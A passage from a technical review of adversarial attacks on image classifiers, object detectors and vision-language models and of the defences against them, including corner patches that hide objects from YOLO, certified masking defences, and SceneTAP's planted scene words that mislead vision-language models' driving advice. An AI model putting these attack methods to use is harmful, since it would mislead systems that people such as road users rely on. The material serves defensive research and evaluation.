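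The adversarially trained network is stable under attack, but its accuracy is low even on clean images. The blurred ResNet-152 scored higher both on clean images (74.0%) and under the MS-COCO version of GAMA (49.7%). The two networks also differ in architecture, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defences. A developer who had only these figures would choose the blur, but it would protect poorly against a generator trained with the blur in place.

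### Attack budgets larger than training budgets

The gap between training and attack budgets isn't peculiar to this experiment. Robust ImageNet classifiers usually train for a budget of 4, and Li and colleagues trained their detectors for 4 or 8. Attacks that use scene context start at about 10:

| Attack budget | Used by | Multiple of 4 | Multiple of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | GAMA, ADC, and the lowest setting in the studies of attack plans | 2.5 | 1.25 |
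| 30 | GLOW and the 2021 attack with helper objects | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 50 | The highest setting of the zero-query attack | 12.5 | 6.25 |

A published robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4 is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy at a budget of 10, which may be far lower. Every perturbation within 4 is also within 10, so a white-box attacker with the larger budget can do at least as much damage.

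A transfer attack can still leave accuracy above that ceiling because it seldom finds the worst perturbation. This probably happened with the ResNet-50, so its 45% accuracy under GAMA is not an estimate of its robustness at a budget of 10.

Developers could train for larger budgets, as Xie and colleagues did with 16, but this generally lowers clean accuracy, and detectors lose a good deal of it even at 4. Attackers would make the comparison easier by also reporting results at 4 and 8. If a scene-based attack works only at budgets well above those used in training, the extra noise may explain its success better than the context.

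### The co-occurrence score

GAMA's captions contain only pairs of classes that appear together, so its false labels might pass a co-occurrence check more often than those of other attacks. Aich and colleagues tested this on classifiers that assign several labels to one photograph, with the surrogate itself as the victim. They perturbed every test image, collected all the label pairs that the classifier then returned, and calculated the share of those pairs that also occur in real photographs. The "context score" is the harmonic mean of this share, p, and the error rate, e:

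context score = 2pe / (p + e)

GAMA had the highest score on both PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO. The study shows the scores only in a chart with a scale from 0.6 to 1.

A higher error rate can raise an attack's context score even if its labels are no more plausible. In the VOC tests where the attacker knew the victim, GAMA's error rate averaged 76% over the three surrogates, and that of BIA, its closest rival, averaged 61%. If 90% of the pairs were plausible for both attacks, GAMA would score 0.83 and BIA 0.72, a clear lead due only to GAMA's higher error rate. On MS-COCO the error rates are almost equal, at 88% and 87%, so a clear lead in context score there would be better evidence that GAMA produces more plausible labels than BIA.

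The score also pools pairs from the whole test set, whereas a real check examines one image at a time. Suppose an attack on 1,000 photographs produces 100 different pairs, 99 of them plausible, but the impossible pair appears in 400 photographs. The share of plausible pairs is 99%, yet a co-occurrence check would flag 400 images. The bypass rate, which ADC's designers reported for their attack, would have directly measured how often the attack gets past such a check.

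### Scene relations or CLIP features

Unlike the older generators, GAMA uses both CLIP's features and captions that describe plausible pairs of objects. The published ablation starts with the image loss alone, then adds the text loss and finally the surrogate loss. Each addition made the attack stronger on both VOC and ImageNet. But no run used captions that name a single object or a pair that never occurs together, so the ablation can't show whether the relations between objects matter.

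Other results suggest that relations between objects matter little. The rival generators were trained on the same scenes as GAMA, so its lead over them reflects what CLIP and the captions add. If relations between objects were important, that lead should be larger against models that analyse scenes. For generators trained on VOC, the average lead over the best rival was 12.7 points on VOC scenes and 13.6 points on ImageNet, where the model under attack gives each picture one label. The two accuracy measures differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

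The supplement also compares five versions of CLIP. The results vary widely, even though the pairs of classes in the captions are the same for every version. With ViT-B/16, the version that Aich and colleagues chose, the average accuracy of six VOC classifiers fell to 32.7%. With ViT-B/32, a closely related version, it fell only to 50.1%, slightly less than the drop to 49.0% with BIA, which doesn't use CLIP. However, the text accompanying the comparison gives ResNet-152 as the surrogate, while the ViT-B/16 results are the same as those reported elsewhere for VGG-19. If the surrogate changed between rows, part of the difference is not due to CLIP.

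Little of a caption's meaning may reach the generator, too. CLIP was trained to give a picture and its description similar features, but the surrogate was never trained to match text. Moving the surrogate's features towards CLIP's features for "car and bicycle" may therefore not make any classifier detect a car and a bicycle in the picture. It may only give the generator varied directions away from the original.

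*Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) criticises this mixing of two feature spaces and keeps them apart. Its generator trains on ImageNet, using text that describes each picture's correct class rather than pairs of objects. In the paper's own comparison, its new loss beat GAMA by 1.87 points, and adding learned prompts raised the lead to 4.65 points. An attacker can evidently benefit from CLIP without using scenes. Most of GAMA's gain probably comes from CLIP's features too, but measuring the share that comes from relations between objects would require a run with unrelated or single-object captions.

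### Other generators trained on scenes

The patch-difference study by Aich, Li and colleagues uses scenes in a simpler way, with no captions and no co-occurrence matrix. Its method, LPD-Attack, compares features at individual positions in the image:

1. Pick a position in the altered image and take the surrogate's features there.
2. Push them away from the clean image's features at the same position.
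3. Pull them towards the clean image's features at 128 other positions.

In a street scene, the features of a person's head might come to resemble those of a bicycle tyre. A second loss pushes the two feature maps apart as a whole. The comparison needs no object labels, and the positions don't have to lie on different objects. The method therefore relies more on the variety within a scene than on knowledge of which objects belong together.

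With the same surrogate, training set and budget as GAMA's defence test, LPD-Attack reduced average accuracy on six ImageNet classifiers from 73.8% to 27.5%. The study tested no defences. GAMA reached 12.0% on the same six architectures, which looks like strong evidence for adding CLIP, but the two studies disagree about the older attacks as well:

| Attack | Accuracy in the LPD-Attack study | Accuracy in the GAMA study |
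|---|---|---|
| GAP | 73.3% | 38.6% |
| CDA | 71.9% | 47.3% |
| TAP | 42.4% | 29.5% |

GAP barely lowers accuracy in one study and halves it in the other. The studies used different training settings, such as batch size and number of passes through the data. Such details can evidently change a result by more than the reported gains of the new methods, so a defence should be tested against several generators that one team has trained in the same way.

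*CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares its own generator with an older one, C-GSP, in targeted attacks on models that process their input before classifying it and on robustly trained networks. The perturbation budget is 16, and one version of the generator is trained on MS-COCO. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues also includes generators, as one of its six families of transfer attack, but its 1,000 test pictures are of the ImageNet type. The detectors that Aich and colleagues attacked with GAMA had no defences, and they tested blurring, purification and adversarial training only on classifiers that give each picture a single label.

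## Patches and text that attack through the surroundings

A patch or a misleading word visibly changes a small area of the image, whereas attack plans and scene-trained generators faintly change the whole image. The patch or word doesn't have to touch the object it affects. Saha and colleagues, for example, used a patch in a corner of the image to stop YOLO from detecting a class of objects.

### One patch in the corner

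The patch measures 100 by 100 pixels in an image of 416 by 416. The attacker starts with a black square and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the detector's score for the target class wherever an object of that class actually appears. Saha and colleagues used photographs from PASCAL VOC in which no target object overlapped the patch. They made some patches for single images. They also trained one universal patch per class on half of the photographs and tested it on the other half.

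A patch can lower mAP without using context by making the detector report many false objects on the patch itself. Saha and colleagues therefore ignored false detections at the patch's position. They also tried a white square, random noise and an unrelated pasted object in the same corner. None of these changed mAP by more than 0.3 points, while patches optimised for each image lowered it from 76.0 to 55.4. The damage therefore comes from the optimised pattern rather than from the presence of an odd object in the corner.

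The universal patches lowered the mean score from 76.9 to 56.2, but the effect varied widely between classes:

| Class | Score without patch | Score with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 79.3 | 29.7 |
| Train | 87.6 | 42.1 |
| Cat | 80.6 | 44.4 |
| Person | 75.4 | 65.2 |
| Dining table | 77.4 | 77.1 |

Aeroplanes usually appear against sky and trains on rails, so a detector may rely on those surroundings. That can't be the whole explanation, because cats have no typical background and their score still fell by 36 points.

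Saha and colleagues call this a blindness attack, but on average the detector still detected many objects. The score may understate the danger, though, because the evaluation counted any box with a confidence above 0.005. An object whose confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.1 could still count as found, but a system that reports only boxes above 0.5 would miss it. On KITTI, the set of driving scenes, universal patches lowered the score for cars from 59.0 to 31.8 and for pedestrians from 51.7 to 34.2. Making the detector relabel objects was harder with a patch in the corner. When the patch was designed to make the detector assign every object in the picture to one target class, the score for those false labels reached only 18.6.

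Distance also limits the attacker. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) moved a patch around a fixed indoor scene and found that it stopped working about 400 pixels from the object's box. The limit depends on patch size, object size and resolution, so 400 pixels is not a safe distance in general. *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling* (2024) likewise describes attacks with patches outside the target's area as harder than attacks with patches on it. Researchers keep developing patches outside the object because they leave its surface untouched. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers*, hide objects with an inconspicuous pattern outside the box. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compares patches on a vehicle's roof with patches around or beside it.

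### Training a detector to look inside the box

Saha and colleagues' own defence, Grad-Defense, discourages the detector from using anything outside an object's box. During training, it measures how strongly the confidence y of each detection depends on each position in an intermediate feature map:

β̂ᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼ / Σ β, with βᵢⱼ = Σₖ | ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ |

Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of channel k at position (i, j). The β̂ values add up to 1, so each one is that position's share of the influence. The defence adds a penalty to YOLO's usual loss. This penalty is minus the sum of β̂ inside the box. If the road around a car supplies 40% of the influence, the penalty is −0.6. If training cuts the road's share to 10%, the penalty falls to −0.9.

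The table compares Grad-Defense with the alternatives that Saha and colleagues tried. They optimised universal patches against each model separately, so the test is white-box.

| Detector | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.09 | 64.84 |
| Trained with objects pasted into unrelated scenes | 65.67 | 60.35 |
| Late layers restricted to 1×1 filters | 59.55 | 59.57 |
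| Adversarial training, 30 steps per patch | 70.47 | 50.47 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000 steps per patch | 64.01 | 41.55 |

The 1×1 filters stop signals from spreading across the picture in the late layers. With these filters the patch had no effect, which is good evidence that it works through the surroundings, but the detector lost 17 points on clean images. Grad-Defense lost less than one point on clean images and recovered 8.6 of the 20.6 points that the patch had removed, but it still lost 11 points under attack. This may be partly because a derivative describes the effect of small changes to the features, while a patch can change them a great deal.

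The detector performed worse with adversarial training than with no defence. The 2,000-step version trained for almost six days and was still inaccurate on clean images, so its training was probably unfinished. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) got better results by alternating between optimising patches and hardening a YOLOv10 detector against them. Detectors from later rounds performed better than those from earlier ones, but new patches optimised against them still reduced performance, and the training only partly restored it.

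Two simpler defences failed once the attacker knew about them. Saha and colleagues trained a small network to spot patches, and it was right on 98.3% of attacked images. When they added the network to the attack's objective, it caught only 5.5%, and the object detector's score stayed almost as low as before, at 57.7. Blurring the image raised the score under attack from 56.2 to 71.5, but patches trained with the blur in place lowered it to 53.3.

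### Covering the patch with a certificate

Masking relies on the fact that a patch has no effect when completely covered. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) tries masks all over the image. It assumes a single square patch and a cautious estimate of its size, so at least one mask must cover the patch wherever it lies.

*PatchCURE* (2023) gives the rule for the size of the masks. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. In an image of 224 by 224, a patch that covers 2% of the area is about 32 pixels wide. With masks 33 pixels apart, each must be 64 pixels wide, and six positions along each side, or 36 masks, are enough. PatchCleanser uses them as follows:

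1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, note the most common label and take each masked image that gave a different one.
3. Add every mask in turn to that image as a second mask. If all the results keep the image's label, return it.
4. If no such label survives, return the most common label from the first round.

Suppose the picture shows a dog and the patch makes the classifier label most masked copies "cat". When a mask covers the patch, the classifier labels that copy "dog" and still does so under any second mask, so PatchCleanser returns "dog". If the classifier labels another copy "fox" because the patch still shows, that label changes when a second mask covers the patch, and PatchCleanser discards it.

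The certificate comes from testing the clean image with the true label known. If the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, no patch that fits inside a mask can change the final answer. The classifier can then give a wrong label only when part of the patch is visible, and one of the second masks will always cover the patch and produce a different label, revealing the error. This guarantee holds for any patch pattern, whether the patch is on the object or in a corner of the image, even against an adaptive attacker who knows the defence fully.

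On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Earlier certified defences had only about 55% clean accuracy. But PatchCleanser needs a classifier that can recognise an object with two large areas masked, and how well a classifier can do this depends on the task. Saxena and Verma (2026) tested it on German traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. Normally trained classifiers had certified accuracies of only 1.7% to 4.8%, because a single mask can hide the small symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. Training a ResNet-50 on signs covered by random pairs of masks raised its certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%. Its accuracy under actual patches was 85.7%, compared with 74.6% for PatchCleanser with a normally trained ResNet-50.

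Other newer methods relax PatchCleanser's assumptions. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the certificate to classifiers that give one image several labels, a setting closer to real scenes. *MRCert* (2026) handles images that already contain a patch when they reach a deployed system, which PatchCleanser's certification can't do because it needs the true label. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) needs no estimate of the patch's size. It finds the learned visual concepts that most influence the prediction and masks the matching pixels. In tests against particular patches covering 1% to 3% of the image, it kept 94.4% to 96.0% accuracy on an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, but this accuracy is not certified.

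### Masking half the scene at a time

An object detector needs a different scheme, because a mask that removes the patch may also remove one of the objects. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image in two, and the detector runs on each part with the other masked, for a total of 120 masked images. If a single patch leaves at least one line uncrossed, one of these images hides it completely, so the defender does not need to estimate the patch's size or shape.

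The same object now turns up in many boxes. ObjectSeeker therefore also runs the detector on the full image and drops a box from a masked image if a full-image box with the same label covers more than 60% of it. It merges the remaining boxes into clusters. An attacker might exploit the dropping step by creating a false box in the full image that replaces a good one. The 60% rule limits this, because the replacement still has to cover at least this share of the real object:

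(0.6 · area of the masked box − its area outside the object) / area of the object

If the object has an area of 100 and the detector finds a box with an area of 50 entirely inside it, the surviving box is guaranteed to cover more than 30% of the object. If 20 of those 50 lie outside the object, the guaranteed share falls to 10%. ObjectSeeker certifies an object if the guaranteed share is above zero for every possible position of the patch.

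Xiang and colleagues report certified recall, the share of all real objects that no patch within the threat model can hide. They separate three patch positions: an over-patch overlaps the object, a far patch is more than 10% of the image's height and width away from it, and a close patch is in between. The figures below are for a square patch covering 1% of the image. The detectors were set to find 80% of objects on clean VOC images and 60% on clean COCO images, so certified recall can't exceed those levels.

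| Detector | Dataset | Far patch | Close patch | Over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | VOC | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR | VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin | COCO | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| YOLOR | COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

Average precision on clean images fell by only about one point. In the first row, ObjectSeeker protects against any far patch for 85% of the objects that the detector normally finds. Making the patch ten times larger hardly changed the figures for far and close patches, but lowered those for patches on the object. The corner patch of Saha and colleagues covers 5.8% of the image and is designed to hide objects, so it is the kind of attack this certificate addresses. None of the other tested defences offers such a clear guarantee against an attack through the surroundings.

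The guarantee is still narrow. An object counts as detected if a box with the right label covers any part of it, which may not be enough for a car that must steer around it. The guarantee doesn't cover patches that add false objects, and it holds only for a single patch. In a test on 200 images, masking pairs of regions gave 51.7% certified recall against two small far patches and 5.1% against two over-patches. The 120 extra detector runs also take a lot of computation, although Xiang and colleagues estimate that eight graphics cards and some optimisation would allow 25 frames a second on VOC.

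### Finding the patch and blacking it out

Localisation methods look for the patch and remove only that area. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) locate patches using two properties that they attribute to all adversarial patches. The first, semantic independence, means that the surroundings give little information about the patch's contents. PAD measures this by sliding a window over the image and computing the mutual information between the window and its neighbours, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The second, spatial heterogeneity, means that the patch differs in image quality from its surroundings. To detect this, PAD resaves the image at several JPEG quality levels and looks for areas that change by an unusual amount.

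PAD combines the two maps with equal weight, keeps the highest 20% of values and removes isolated specks, which leaves the suspicious area. It then uses SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, to get exact outlines, and blacks out every segment that mostly overlaps that area. PAD needs no training on attacks and works with any detector.

Jing and colleagues tested PAD on photographs of pedestrians. These are the mAP scores with Faster R-CNN:

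| Attack | No defence | ObjectSeeker | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.13 | 95.96 | 96.11 |
| Corner patch, 75 by 75 pixels | 52.52 | 52.03 | 96.36 |
| Corner patch, 100 by 100 pixels | 3.84 | 4.61 | 96.26 |
| Three printable patches on people | 49.99–67.40 | 48.47–64.32 | 84.55–88.95 |
| Six natural-looking patches on people | 47.66–74.30 | 38.53–71.32 | 68.40–89.21 |

PAD handles a patch away from the object, and it located every corner patch in this test. But those patches were plain noise made with DPatch, an attack that disturbs both labels and boxes and can lower mAP through false detections. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the damage came through the surroundings. ObjectSeeker's poor scores don't contradict its certificate, which covers only hidden objects and a single patch, because nearly every visible person in the last two rows carried a patch.

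PAD had more difficulty finding natural-looking patches, locating between 31% and 81% of them, depending on the design. Jing and colleagues note that differences in image quality fade when someone prints a patch and photographs it with the scene. PAD still reduced the attack's success to 2.27% on APRICOT, a set of real photographs with printed patches meant to cause false detections. All the attacks in these tests came from earlier papers and were not designed to evade PAD.

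Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, ran a much broader comparison of 11 defences with 13 attacks and 11 detectors. With no defence, attacked pedestrians had a mean average precision of 30.7. Three defences raised it to about 76:

| Defence | Mean score | Lowest score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | Under 0.1 seconds |
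| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | About 30 seconds |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | About 0.5 seconds |

NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that don't look like ordinary image content, and NAPGuard is a detector trained on patches. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet prevented more attacks, so locating patches precisely is a poor measure of protection. PAD takes half a minute per image, which is too slow for a moving vehicle. More seriously, Zheng and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. Defences with complex or random components, or built on properties common to all patches, held up relatively well. The benchmark mostly tests patches placed on pedestrians to hide them from detection, so it provides little evidence about patches elsewhere in the scene.

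Patch defences also struggle with high-resolution street scenes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD on four driving datasets. PAD lowered the attack's success rate from 54.4% to 48.1% on nuImages, but on KITTI the rate rose from 38.4% to 50.7%. PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes blacked out buildings behind pedestrians instead. NAPGuard's accuracy at finding patches, measured at the usual overlap threshold, fell by half.

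In *AdROD* (2026), a detector for driving scenes, a second network generates several versions of the detector, and the system uses them together instead of looking for patches. In its designers' adaptive tests, patches optimised on a set of such versions still hid objects from the basic detector but transferred poorly to the full system. Optimising the patches to make all the versions respond alike didn't help, because that aim conflicted with hiding the object. Earlier defences built on variation between models have failed when outsiders tested them, so this result needs independent confirmation.

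### Words that suit the scene

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures and also read any text in them. A typographic attack exploits this by adding a misleading word to the scene. In one example from *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024), pedestrians are crossing in front of a car, and the model should advise slowing down. When the word "Proceed" is added to the picture, the model advises the car to proceed.

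Earlier attacks printed a misleading word across the middle of the image or on a white margin, where a person would notice it at once. SceneTAP is designed to make the word look like part of the scene. Given the image, the question and the correct answer, the language model GPT-4o picks a plausible wrong answer and a surface where writing would be normal, such as a wall or a poster, and then reviews its plan. An image generator draws the word on that surface. The attacker needs no access to the victim model's parameters.

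Scene context affects both which words work best in an attack and where to put them. In a test with 100 pairs of images and questions, Cao and colleagues put words in the centre of each image and measured how often the open model LLaVA-1.5 changed a correct answer. Words worked best when they were possible answers to the question and related to what the picture showed, such as "bracelet" when the question asks what is on someone's wrist. In two further examples, the attack was stronger when the word was near the object the question asked about.

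The table gives the reported success rates, in per cent, for two of the four models tested. The rates are well above zero even without added text, so they include ordinary mistakes. The increase when text is added is a better measure of the attack's effect.

| Questions | GPT-4o, no text | Word in centre | SceneTAP | LLaVA, no text | Word in centre | SceneTAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 0.2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 43.8 | 39.4 |
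| Visual attributes | 3.1 | 10.8 | 14.9 | 10.8 | 19.5 | 28.2 |
| Counting | 2.4 | 6.8 | 15.3 | 16.3 | 46.1 | 65.0 |
| Common sense | 6.6 | 26.0 | 39.0 | 9.7 | 42.9 | 44.3 |
| Driving scenes | 47.1 | 50.9 | 73.4 | 65.6 | 68.3 | 80.0 |
| General questions | 35.6 | 39.8 | 52.4 | 27.4 | 32.6 | 55.4 |

On average, SceneTAP raised the error rate by 18 points for GPT-4o and by 31 for the three open models. The published rates for one open model, MiniGPT-v2, are identical for visual attributes and counting under every attack, so one set may be a copying error. On driving questions, a word in the centre of the image raised GPT-4o's error rate by 4 points, while SceneTAP raised it by 26. All four models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may respond differently.

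Some of the gain may come from the image generator redrawing part of the picture rather than from the meaning of the word. The redrawing could damage the evidence for the right answer. Drawing a harmless word in the same place would separate the two effects, but none of the five settings in the study's ablation does this. The evidence that the text looks natural is also modest. ChatGPT rated the naturalness of SceneTAP's pictures between 4.7 and 6.1 out of 10, which is higher than the 0.1 to 3.3 for older attacks but still middling.

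Cao and colleagues also printed the planned words, stuck them up in four real scenes and photographed the results. The photographs misled several models, including ChatGPT, but four cases are too few to establish a success rate. The attacker also has to guess what the model will be asked before putting up the sign. This is difficult if the target is a general assistant, but easier if it is a model in a vehicle that is asked the same few questions about every scene.

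### Encoders trained against pixel noise

LLaVA and many similar models receive their picture through the image encoder of CLIP, so making that encoder robust might seem an obvious remedy. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, retrains the encoder with an objective close to that of adversarial training:

min over φ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x) ‖² ]

Here φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the new one. The new encoder learns to give a perturbed image the same features that the original gives the clean image, so it can replace CLIP without retraining the language model.

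FARE's training objective gives no reason to expect resistance to added words. A photograph of a wall with "veggies" written on it is another clean image x, so training teaches the new encoder to give it the same features as CLIP did. If those features conveyed the misleading word to the language model, a perfect FARE encoder's features would too. An imperfect encoder might read small print less well and so resist the attack by accident, but it would also misread real signs.

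Double Visual Defense, from 2025, applies adversarial training earlier and more widely, when the encoder first learns from captioned pictures and again when the whole model learns to follow instructions. It doesn't tie the encoder to the original CLIP's features. But its threat model is still noise within an l∞ bound, and training on web captions probably encourages a model to read text in pictures. Robustness to pixel noise is not evidence that either method resists SceneTAP. None of the three open models that Cao and colleagues attacked uses an adversarially trained encoder.

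To defend against text attacks, some researchers have tried to separate how CLIP processes written words from how it processes the rest of an image, and others have adjusted a model's parameters to make typographic attacks less effective. Cao and colleagues regard the robustness of existing defences as limited. All of these defences face the difficulty that a useful model has to read. A driving system that ignored all writing would be safe from a poster saying "Proceed" but would also miss a "Road closed" sign.

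### Area, location and meaning

Suppose a patch like that of Saha and colleagues changes each of its 30,000 colour values by 100 levels. The table compares it with noise that changes every value in the same image by 8 levels.

| Measure | Noise over the whole image | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a value (l∞) | 8 | 100 |
| l2 size | 5,764 | 17,321 |
| Average change over all values | 8 | 5.8 |
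| Share of values changed | 100% | 5.8% |

Although the patch far exceeds the l∞ budget, it changes the picture less on average. Raising the budget to 100 would allow the patch, but would also let the attacker change every other pixel by 100, which is enough to repaint most of the scene. No model could be accurate under such a budget, so a defender needs a limit that describes what the attacker can do.

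For a classifier, that limit can be area, as in PatchCleanser. An area limit fits an attacker who can stick one small object anywhere but can't cover the whole view. For a detector, ObjectSeeker's results show that location matters more than area. A defender who can stop strangers from attaching things to vehicles, but not from renting a billboard, could reasonably rely on ObjectSeeker's higher certified recall for patches far from the object.

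PatchCleanser and PAD are both poorly suited to attacks that use text. A word on a poster may cover less than 2% of the picture, so a mask could hide it, but PatchCleanser's vote requires a fixed set of labels, and a vision-language model answers in sentences. PAD assumes that a patch differs from the rest of the picture in image quality and is unrelated to its surroundings. A printed sign photographed with the rest of the scene has the same image quality and may suit its surroundings. A consistency check that compares object labels would not flag a poster in a street, because the two normally appear together.

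The defender would have to limit which writing may influence which answer. Advice about speed should depend on a speed-limit sign but not on a word on a pedestrian's shirt. The system could test for this by asking the model the same question with the writing covered. If the answer is "slow down" with the word covered and "proceed" with it visible, the system could keep the safer answer or ask a person. This test would fail for questions about the writing itself, and an attacker could still imitate an official sign, which the model is supposed to follow.
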